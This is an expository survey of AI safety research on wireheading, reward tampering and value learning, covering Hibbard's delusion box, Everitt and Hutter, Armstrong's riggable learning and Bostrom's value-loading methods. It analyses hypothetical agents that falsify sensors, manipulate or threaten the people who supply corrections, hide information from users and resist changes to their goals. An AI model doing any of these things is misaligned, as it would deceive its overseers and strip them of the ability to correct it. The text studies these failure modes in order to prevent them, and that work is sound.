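In Hibbard's first example, the environment consists of three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is either 0 or 1. They change at each step by these rules:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol ⊕ means "1 if exactly one of the two is 1, otherwise 0". The rule for *s* holds with probability 0.99, and in the remaining cases *s* takes the opposite value. The other two rules always hold. As long as *s* follows its rule, the variables usually repeat a cycle of seven steps:

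| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *v* (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(If all three are 0, they stay at 0 until *s* breaks its rule.)

The agent has two sensors, which normally show *s* and *v*. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that disconnects the sensors and makes them show whatever two values the agent chooses. At each step, the agent guesses 0 or 1. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" by its sensors, and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot influence any of the three variables.

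For a long training period, the agent only learns. The visible pairs repeat in a sequence of seven, which is too long for a world with only two binary variables. If the agent flips the switch for a few steps and flips it back, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been anyway, so the position in the sequence must be stored somewhere outside the sensors. Hibbard argues that the agent will almost certainly learn the true rules from such evidence, including the 0.99. To check that no equally short set of rules would fit, he wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values. Only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The agent then matches the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" to *r* in its model and begins its real task.

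According to Proposition 3, the agent will not flip the switch to manipulate its observations. Its expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess about *r* is right. False readings cannot raise that probability, because they do not change *r* and the agent's model represents them as false. They also hide *s* and *v*, which the agent needs to work out *r*.

In his book, Hibbard puts the share of correct guesses at 0.99 for an agent that keeps watching and 0.5 for one that stays blind. By his own rules, the watching agent can do slightly better than that. The hidden variable is a copy of the value that *s* had one step earlier, which the agent has just seen, so it can always guess correctly. An agent that disconnects its sensors can keep counting along the cycle in its head, but it will not notice when *s* breaks its rule, and these unseen changes accumulate. His rules give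 the following figures for an agent that has learned the model perfectly:

| Consecutive steps with false readings | Probability that the next guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

The agent loses very little from a single blind step, but even that small loss is enough to make it reject the switch, from which it gains nothing.

Hibbard's second example has a utility function that refers to a variable the agent can see. The variable keeps the same value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, and the agent has to guess its next value. An agent that watches the variable can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a blind agent.

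### How far the examples reach

Hibbard acknowledged that he had argued from examples and had not proved that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. His examples also favour his conclusion, because the agent's whole task is to guess correctly, so it always needs fresh information. He expected the same behaviour elsewhere because an agent has to sharpen its estimates of the state of the world to maximize utility, but that is true only if better estimates would improve its decisions. An agent that values *r* being 1 but cannot influence or guess it would be indifferent to the switch, like the chess machine after the game has ended. False readings bring no gain under this kind of utility function, but they do not always bring a loss.

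Hibbard pointed out that the same thing happens in a deterministic world. If *s* always followed its rule, an agent that had learned the model could keep track of the cycle forever without looking, so it would place no extra value on observing. In his book, he answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly. He did not need to appeal to physics, because an agent has reason to keep looking whenever it is uncertain about something that matters to its choices. A deterministic world too complicated to predict would leave it just as uncertain.

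Matching a specification to the agent's model is a more serious difficulty. Hibbard says that designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can program the model themselves and define utility on it directly, while designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write a specification at all. The physical world is in between, and he assumes that designers can write specifications flexible enough to match the right structures. One of his examples is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. He leaves open how the agent would match "John Smith" and "healthy" to parts of its model, and he accepts that a specification might match nothing or several things.

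The agent could also match a term in its utility function to the wrong part of its model. A good model of a hospital includes John Smith's body, the monitor beside his bed and the chart that records his condition. During training, all three would usually agree. If the agent matched "healthy" to the chart, it could maximize its utility by falsifying the chart, and it would still have reason to observe the chart accurately. This error cannot occur in the three-variable example because only one variable is hidden.

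Hibbard conceded in 2013 that his approach needs an accurate model. He thought that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. He wrote that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But the hospital agent can have a model that is accurate in every detail and a utility function that refers to the wrong part of it.

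### Utility functions that endorse delusion

Everitt and Hutter formalize this problem in an appendix to their 2016 paper, which is mainly about agents that learn their utility function. They divide the state of the world *s* into an inner state, which includes the chessboard, and a function *d<sub>s</sub>*, which describes how the agent has distorted its own reward sensor. They prove that if utility depends only on the inner state, the distortion doesn't affect utility, so the agent has no incentive to create one.

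Utility functions over states do not have to ignore the distortion, however. Their counterexample is

$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

where *u′* gives the reward that an undistorted sensor would report. This is a utility function over states of the world, as opponents of reward signals recommended, but what it values is the reading on the sensor. It gives the maximum of 1 to any state in which the agent has fixed the sensor at 1. The agent is under no delusion about its situation, because it knows that the reading is false and the reading is what it values. Everitt and Hutter conclude that using a state-based utility function does not guarantee that an agent will avoid wireheading.

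They add in a footnote that Hibbard told them his model-based functions differed in spirit from their functions of the inner state, but they think a similar argument applies to both. In either case, the designer has to make utility depend on the board and not on the sensor, even though both are parts of the same world. This is especially hard if the agent stores its model of the world in a neural network, because designers may not be able to tell which part of the network represents what.

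The separation does not have to be perfect. If distorting the sensor can change the utility of a state by at most a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε by doing so, and the distortion is not worthwhile if it loses the agent more than that elsewhere. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest utility functions that add up value over many small parts of the state, for instance by giving equal weight to every place with a happy person in it. A false reading in one small part would then add little to the total. This works only if the agent's representation is laid out roughly like the real world and the distortion affects only a small part of that representation. They leave open how plausible these assumptions are.

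### Ontological crises

Even a specification that matches the right thing may stop doing so when the agent revises its model. De Blanc (2011) discussed this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the year before Hibbard's paper appeared. He uses "ontology" to mean the set of things and states that an agent uses to describe the world. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan.

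A utility function defined on perceptions avoids this crisis, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same however the agent revises its model of physics. De Blanc noted that AIXI takes this approach, but he found it unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them that the agent may try to manipulate. A goal about the world is harder to fake, but it may lose its meaning when the agent's model changes.

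He proposed translating the old utility function into the new model. For each state in the new model, the agent calculates the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old model. The agent chooses the translation that comes closest to letting each model reproduce the other's predictions. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

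De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, his program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The translated utility function gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

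The goal of reaching the end of the corridor is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has got there. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would assign a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. Nothing in the corridor determines whether the designer would have agreed with these values. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it applies only to small models with a finite number of states. He mainly hoped to get others to work on the problem.

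Hibbard's agent would instead keep the original specification and match it again to the new model. He wanted the agent to repeat this as it gathered experience, so that its utility function would better approximate what its designers meant. But each new match can change what the agent values, so the agent may resist it as it would any other change to its goal. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that the agent might remove these updates from its own design, which would make any mistake in the current match permanent.

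## Would an agent that learns its values tamper with the evidence?

A designer who cannot write down the right utility function could instead build an agent that learns it. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey called such an agent a value learner and offered it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. It starts with a pool of possible utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. It chooses actions by the rule

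$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h_{1:m}} P(h_{1:m} \mid h, a) \sum_U U(h_{1:m})\, P(U \mid h_{1:m})$$

This is the rule of Dewey's reinforcement learner, AI-RL, except that an inner sum replaces the total reward. The sum is the average value of a history over all the functions in the pool. Each function *U* is weighted by the probability that it is the right one, given everything in that history. The designer has to supply the pool and the rule for assigning these probabilities, and that rule determines what the agent treats as evidence.

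### The sandwich drone

The probabilities in the inner sum are the ones the agent would have at the end of the history, not the ones it has now. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose that delivering to the right place is worth 1, delivering to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone used its present probabilities, either destination would be worth 0.5 whatever it had learned, so checking would only lose it 0.1. If it uses the probabilities it will have after checking, it expects 0.9 from checking and 0.5 from guessing, so it checks.

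The post also notes that the inner sum depends only on the history, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer with one fixed, complicated utility function. It has reason to protect its learning rule, but not its current belief about which function in the pool is right. That makes it easier to correct than an agent with a single hand-written function, as long as the correction counts as evidence under that rule.

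Approximation can undo this advantage. No real agent can consider every history to the end of its life. An agent that looks only *N* steps ahead would prefer its next self to look *N* − 1 steps ahead, so that both care about the same period. A comment under the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. Two years later he will start to worry about repaying it, which spoils the plan, so he has reason to stop his later self from caring. An approximate value learner might interfere with its own future values in the same way.

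### Dewey's condition

The "hedonistic" chess agent replaced its utility function because it judged the future by the values it would have later. According to the post, a value learner avoids this fault because its updates are an abstract process, not a physical one. If the agent overwrote the memory where it stores its probabilities, it would behave differently later, but under the rule it uses to score histories today, the overwriting would not count as evidence for anything.

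A value learner could still try to bring about a history that counts as evidence for an easy goal. Dewey claimed that it cannot do this on purpose, provided that its probabilities are well behaved. The condition is that, for every action *a* and every function *U*,

$$\sum_{h_{1:m}} P(h_{1:m} \mid h, a)\, P(U \mid h_{1:m}) = P(U \mid h)$$

The left side is the probability the agent will later assign to *U*, averaged over everything it might see. The condition allows the agent to learn. Checking the customer's location will move the drone's probability of "home" from 50 per cent to either 0 or 100, but the drone assigns these outcomes equal probability, so the average is still 50.

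The condition holds automatically if the agent's beliefs about the world and about the right utility function form one consistent set of probabilities, and its actions do not affect which function is right. If a designer writes the rule for evidence separately, the condition may fail. Suppose the rule is "the customer is wherever his phone reports", and the drone can make the phone report "home". A drone that is 50 per cent sure the customer is at home then expects to become certain of it by tampering. If home is the shorter flight, the drone has a reason to tamper. A drone with consistent beliefs would know that it had faked the report and would remain 50 per cent sure.

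*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a test for such failures. An AI learns the harmless task of flagging pictures of the digit 9, and people supply the corrections that update its values. The design is faulty if pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would have positive expected utility for the AI. The post's remedy is to have the agent plan with a model in which its actions do not influence the corrections, even if they actually do. The post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink".

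### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out how an agent might manipulate its own learning. He noted that a machine that learns its values by asking people questions could, for example, ask when they are tired, phrase the questions in a leading way, bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and answer the questions itself.

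His main example is an agent that is unsure whether cakes or deaths are good and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before it acts it can ask its programmers, whose answer would remove its uncertainty.

| Situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, future judged by present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer unknown, future judged by later values | 2 | 1.5 |
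| Agent knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Same, but the agent can make three cakes or one death | 3 | 1.5 |

Without asking, the agent causes three deaths, each worth half a point to it. In the top row it makes the same mistake as a drone that judges by its present values. Armstrong calls this the naive problem, and the formula with later values solves it. (He remarks in a footnote that Dewey's paper partly mixes the two approaches, because it does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.)

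The second row is an instance of I. J. Good's theorem that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the idea from learning facts to refining values. Good's theorem covers genuine information, but not answers that the agent can arrange to receive or avoid.

In the third row, the agent can predict the answer, but its values stay evenly divided until someone tells it. It therefore avoids asking and causes three deaths. In the last row, it wants to hear "cake" so much that it would sacrifice up to 1.5 points to get the answer. Both cases violate Dewey's condition, which Armstrong calls "conservation of expected ethics". Under this condition, an agent that knows what its values will be should already have them.

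Armstrong then showed that the condition is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is which before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is moral, it will make three of whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. Suppose also that if it asks, it will be told that the moral option is the hard one. It would then make one of the hard thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids asking. Yet the condition holds, because the probability that cake is good is one half whether the agent asks or not. Asking instead lowers the probability that cake is good *given that cake is easy* from one half to zero.

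Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact at all. He did not know how to build an agent that met this requirement and suspected it might be too strong to be useful.

He offered a cruder design that he could specify. When a signal switches the agent from utility function *u* to *v*, the agent receives a fixed adjustment that cancels the difference in expected value. If it expected 6 from keeping *u* and expects 10 from having *v*, the adjustment is −4, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But an agent that is indifferent to its future values will sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain in what it values now. It might also let its updating machinery decay, or build other agents without it.

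### Learning utility from reward

The most obvious evidence about a supervisor's values is the reward he gives. In 2016 Everitt and Hutter studied an agent that uses reward as evidence, an approach they called value reinforcement learning. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s*, and then sees a reward *r*. If it has not tampered with its sensor, *r* equals *u\**(*s*), the value of that state under the supervisor's true utility function. The agent does not know *u\**, so it starts by assigning a probability *C*(*u*) to each candidate function *u*, then discards every candidate that does not fit the reward.

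With no further safeguard, this agent is a reinforcement learner in disguise. After it sees *r* in state *s*, the only functions left are those with *u*(*s*) = *r*. Whatever their relative probabilities, the average value they give to *s* is

$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r$$

as long as at least one function in the pool fits. The value of an action is therefore the reward the agent expects to see, exactly as for a plain reinforcement learner. Dewey's formula judges a state by the beliefs the agent will have afterwards, and here a false reward produces whatever beliefs make that state look good.

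Their chess example has two possible outcomes, a neutral position and a loss. The agent considers two utility functions:

| Function | Probability | Value of the neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*<sub>1</sub> (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent could keep the game neutral, which is worth 0 under both functions, or lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only *u*<sub>2</sub> gives a loss a value of 1, so the agent expects that tampering would make it certain of *u*<sub>2</sub>, even though it began by thinking *u*<sub>2</sub> the less likely function. It therefore chooses to lose and tamper, because it values that at 1 and the neutral game at 0.

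### Allowing only consistent actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy uses two probabilities that the agent already computes. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that its sensor will show *r* in state *s*, taking any tampering into account. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the right utility function gives *s* the value *r*. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal for every reward, in every state the action might lead to.

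The rule excludes losing with the sensor fixed at 1, because the agent is certain the reading will be 1 but believes a loss has only a one-in-three chance of being worth 1. It allows losing with an accurate sensor, because the agent then gives both the reading and the value of the loss a 2/3 probability of being −1 and a 1/3 probability of being 1. Every allowed action leaves the agent's expected beliefs about utility functions unchanged, which is Dewey's condition. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not tell a person whether there is milk, although seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding up a picture of milk while looking.

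For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to an average over the agent's present beliefs:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

Keeping the game neutral still scores 0. Losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. The agent only has to be able to report the two probabilities. The designer does not have to list the actions that corrupt a sensor or find the part of the agent's model that represents the sensor.

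The rule still permits some distortions. The agent could fix its sensor at 0 while the game is neutral, since both functions predict a 0 there, but it would gain nothing. Everitt and Hutter say the rule also permits losing with a sensor that swaps 1 and −1, which seems to be a slip. The agent would predict a reading of 1 with probability 2/3, while its beliefs imply 1/3, so the rule excludes the action. Without the rule, the action would score 1/3 and the agent would prefer it to honest play.

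An agent could maximize the simplified formula directly, with no rule about actions. But over many steps it would judge the future by its current beliefs, so it would have a reason to stop itself from learning, like the agent in the top row of the cake table.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, inverted, fixed at the lowest reward or fixed at the highest. The model had seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could move to any state. A plain reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The constrained agent estimated the probabilities of the ten functions from two states known to have accurate sensors, and then chose only among permitted actions. Under most settings, the permitted actions led only to states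 with accurate sensors.

The experiment confirms the algebra, but only in a world small enough for the agent to consult an exact table of probabilities. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work. The designer has to supply a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions wherever its sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the prior from states the designer can guarantee are free of tampering, as in the experiment, but they don't know how well this works if no prior over the pool of utility functions fits exactly. If the pool contains a function that treats the sensor reading itself as utility, that function fits every reward the agent sees, accurate or not, so no evidence can eliminate it.

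### Why the designer has to supply something

No learning method, however clever, could remove the need for such assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false, but it could equally suspect that the reward for baking cakes is false and the shower reward is real.

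Their proof pairs any world with a mirror world in which every true reward *r* between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − *r*, and the sensor errors change so that the agent sees exactly the same readings. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. If every kind of sensor error is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. They also show that agents that allow for corrupt rewards can still do almost as badly as possible, even when the designer can vouch for some states and limit the number of corrupt ones.

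More varied evidence helps because the agent can check one source against another. A robot that can learn about the shower only by standing in it has to rely on the sensor that the shower breaks. It has other evidence to compare if it also learns from stories, or from a supervisor's judgement of situations the robot is not in. Everitt and Krakovna's group judged such methods safer than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what a person wants from what the person does. In their example of that method failing, the agent misreads the supervisor's action in one state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overestimates the state's value.

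### Rigging the lesson

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) returned to agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent it asks recommends. Success as a banker is worth a reward of 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because reward is easier to earn in banking.

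Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, the goal it ends up with. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so loses it 1 point under either goal, because it would still score 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor. It could already predict her answer, and under either goal it would have scored higher by asking its father. They prove that the goals of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent accepts a guaranteed loss under every goal it might learn.

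An unriggable process satisfies Dewey's condition but can still fail badly. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it wants its opponent to win. The goal "White should win" has a probability of one half whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter condition of 2015 would rule this out, because the action changes the probability of the goal given that the coin lands heads.

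Armstrong and colleagues want a stronger property. In an uninfluenceable process, the right goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if its parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the goals in the equivalent process can be ones that nobody intended. For example, if the parents' answers are independent, the equivalent goal in a world where both would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

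They also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to maximize the goal that person *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

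The experimenters tested this on a small grid. A robot started with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move subtracted 0.1 from its reward. The standard robot gave each goal a probability of one half until it reached a parent, then adopted the goal that parent named. The counterfactual robot pursued the goal its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her, and the experimenters treated her answer as correct.

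| What the robot knows at the start | What the standard robot learns to do | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the correct goal | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate even chance | Asks its father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
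| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks its father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard robot walks to its mother for an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears her give it. In the second row, the robot refuses to ask her, for the same reason that Armstrong's earlier agent caused three deaths.

These robots learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, rather than by working out the consequences of asking. They learned to exploit the rule for updating their goal because doing so had been rewarded in earlier episodes, so manipulating the evidence does not require an agent that plans like AIXI. However, the designers gave the robots easy access to the rule and both parents.

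Armstrong and colleagues concede that an uninfluenceable process is hard to specify. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to decide a great deal in advance. A rule about asking a parent also needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". Hibbard's agents had the same difficulty in matching a specification to a learned model.

### Learning from people

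In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual method with a more direct one, in which the agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as it can, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. It accepts correction without needing to be indifferent to it. Under assumptions like those for agents that plan with their current reward function, the direct learner's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

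Even an agent that only wants information can do harm. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might forcibly interrogate the user. If its learning process is uninfluenceable, it has no reason to bias the answer, but it still has a reason to get the answer quickly.

The direct learner also needs a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible set of wishes. The designer has to write this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from experience. Designers often assume that people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Feedback that the agent has corrupted may not follow this pattern, and if the rule doesn't allow for corruption, the agent will treat that feedback as genuine. A counterfactual learner can estimate from experience what the user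 would have done in an imagined case, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that case.

People may also still be learning how to get what they want, so their early choices are poor evidence of it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer that tries to infer such a person's goal by watching them. They consider two kinds of learner: one whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and one whose behaviour becomes Boltzmann-rational over time. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their observer only watches, so it cannot tamper with the evidence. An assistant that acts would face the same inference problem and could also influence the behaviour it learns from.

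An assistant may even have reason to restrict what a person sees when the two share exactly the same goal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, analyse a game in which only the human knows the reward function, both players try to maximize it, and neither sees the whole world. They find three motives for the assistant to take actions that give the human less information:

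- It may know something the human does not and have no other way to communicate it. An assistant that knows one product on a list is faulty could, for example, hide that product.
- If the human simply picks whatever has the best immediate result, hiding information can work as a question, because the human's choice then reveals a preference.
- If the human makes more mistakes when given complete information, the assistant may hide some of it to make the decision easier.

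The assistant no longer has a motive to hide information as a way of learning the human's preferences if she plays optimally or can tell it her preferences directly. Emmons and colleagues also prove that the best pair of strategies never requires the assistant's policy as a whole to interfere, although the policy may include individual actions that hide something. A human who knows that policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, but with more uncertainty. In their experimental model, the more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

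## Which ways of giving a machine its values remained by 2014?

By 2012, some writers thought a footnote was enough to make the case against reward signals. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked what goals to give a machine too powerful for anyone to stop. They had in mind a machine with a utility function over states of the world. Their third footnote set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents", citing Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, for the claim that such an agent may hijack its own reward. Soares (2015), also in the third footnote of his paper, *The Value Learning Problem*, wrote that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control over its reward channel.

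Muehlhauser and Helm's second reason for leaving out reinforcement learners was that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This fairly describes AIXI, but not every reward maximizer. The reinforcement learner in Ring and Orseau's second model modeled its code as part of the environment and protected it.

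### Writing the function out by hand

Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an unstoppable genie that would return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles it was given, to the letter and forever. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told.

Suppose the principle is to maximize pleasure. If "pleasure" means the brain activity that neuroscientists associate with enjoyment, the genie could rewire people to maximize that activity while they lie on the ground. If it means anything that works as a reward signal, the genie could build trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest possible value. Either way, the genie would fill the world with wireheads, even though it has a utility function over states of the world and no reward channel.

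Other principles also fail. A genie told to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires could change them into desires that are easier to satisfy. A rule against harming humans would need exact definitions of "harm" and "human". Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that people know their own values well enough to write them down. In one experiment they describe, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed the switch. The rest readily explained their choice, and some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

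In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reached a similar conclusion about writing out a utility function, the first of eight methods he compared. A programmer could list a value for every position in tic-tac-toe, since nine squares with three possible contents allow at most 19,683 arrangements. For anything much more complicated, the programmer needs a general rule. If the rule is to maximize happiness, the programmer must ultimately define happiness in terms that a programming language contains, such as arithmetic operations and memory addresses, not just in terms of other human concepts such as enjoyment.

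Bostrom compared human values to vision. Finding a pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless, but the brain does an enormous amount of work to turn nerve signals into a picture of the room. He thought human values were also far more complex than they seem. Hand-coding might work for goals that limit a machine's activities, or for a very simple goal such as calculating digits of pi if the programmer didn't care what else happened. He judged it "hopelessly out of reach" for a powerful machine meant to promote human values, though he conceded in an endnote that better software libraries might conceivably change this one day.

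Soares expected that designers would fail to fix a bad definition by patching each problem as they noticed it. His example was Hibbard's abandoned proposal for a machine that maximizes signs of human happiness. The machine would fill the world with easily made mechanical figures that look happy. If the designers insist on real humans, it could drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it could stimulate people's brains directly. Each patch rules out one method, but the machine still seeks the highest count of happy-looking things. Because the count doesn't measure how big those things are or whether they matter morally, the machine will sacrifice both whenever doing so raises the count.

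### Evolution and reinforcement

Evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, so programmers might try to breed machines that have them. They would generate random variants, keep those that score well on a test, and repeat. Bostrom objected that the search might find a machine that passes the test in a way nobody intended. Soares gives the example of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who in 2002 used an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A test that covered everything the programmers cared about would prevent such results, but writing one would require solving the value-loading problem. Bostrom also objected on moral grounds that breeding humanlike minds could mean creating and discarding huge numbers of minds that can suffer, which he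 called "mind crime".

Bostrom's argument about reinforcement learning depends on the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. He pointed out that a program that learns backgammon from rewards is only learning which positions lead to reward, though it may seem to be learning values. Its final goal, so far as it has one, stays the same however long it trains. Bostrom therefore considered wireheading a likely outcome for any reinforcement agent with a good enough model of the world.

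Bostrom extended the argument to designs that keep the evaluator inside the machine. In an actor-critic system, one module chooses actions to minimize the disapproval of another module, which scores them. A capable actor might find it easiest to alter or remove the critic, which Bostrom compared to a dictator dissolving parliament. Curt Welch had made much the same objection to Dewey's draft in 2011. Bostrom thought that denying the actor access to the critic would work only for limited systems.

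Bostrom narrowed the claim in an endnote. Sutton defines reinforcement learning by the problem it solves, so any method that is good at earning reward counts. Bostrom acknowledged that an agent with quite different final goals might earn reward very well, and that his argument would not apply to it. He thought the argument did apply to most methods in actual use, but he gave no evidence for this. "The final goal remains reward" is therefore an assumption about how the agent works, and he did not show that training produces such an agent. He also left room for reinforcement learning as one component of a safe machine, if a motivation system built on something other than reward controlled it, though designers would still have to find that system by other means.

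### Borrowing from human development

People acquire complicated goals without anyone programming those goals. In what Bostrom called associative value accretion, a machine would begin with simple preferences and a disposition to form new ones from experience. Imprinting in chicks is a little like this, because a chick's genes don't specify what its mother looks like but make it want to stay close to a suitable moving object it sees on its first day. Human genes can similarly lead someone to care about a particular person, although that goal contains far more information than the genes could hold.

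Bostrom thought the mechanism by which humans acquire values would be hard to reproduce, and that it probably depends on the details of human brains. A machine with a rough copy might generalize from its experiences differently than a human would and end up with goals nobody intended. As it matures, the machine may also switch the mechanism off to protect the goals it has already acquired. This would be disastrous if it happened just before the machine acquired the right goals, though welcome once it had them.

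*Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, questions that prediction by asking why a machine would try to stop its values from changing when people rarely do. Bostrom had suggested several answers, among them that people are poorly described as utility maximizers and have no convenient way to keep their values from changing. They do sometimes try, for instance by avoiding bad company. If these answers are right, the danger depends on how closely the machine resembles the realistic agent, which foresees changes to its goals and judges them by its present ones. A machine built to acquire values as people do might not resemble it much.

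Motivational scaffolding gives a machine simple temporary goals at first and replaces them once it understands the world well enough to represent better ones. The temporary goals are still final goals while they last, so the machine has reason to resist the replacement. Bostrom suggested limiting its ability to strategize, or making acceptance of its programmers' changes one of the temporary goals. He thought the method might hold considerable promise, but warned against using it as an excuse to delay work on control until human-level AI arrives.

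Engineers could scan a human brain in detail and run it as software. The emulation would start with human values, which its makers could adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs. Bostrom left open whether these adjustments would be precise enough to keep the values intact as the emulation became superintelligent, and he expected ethical objections to experiments on emulations.

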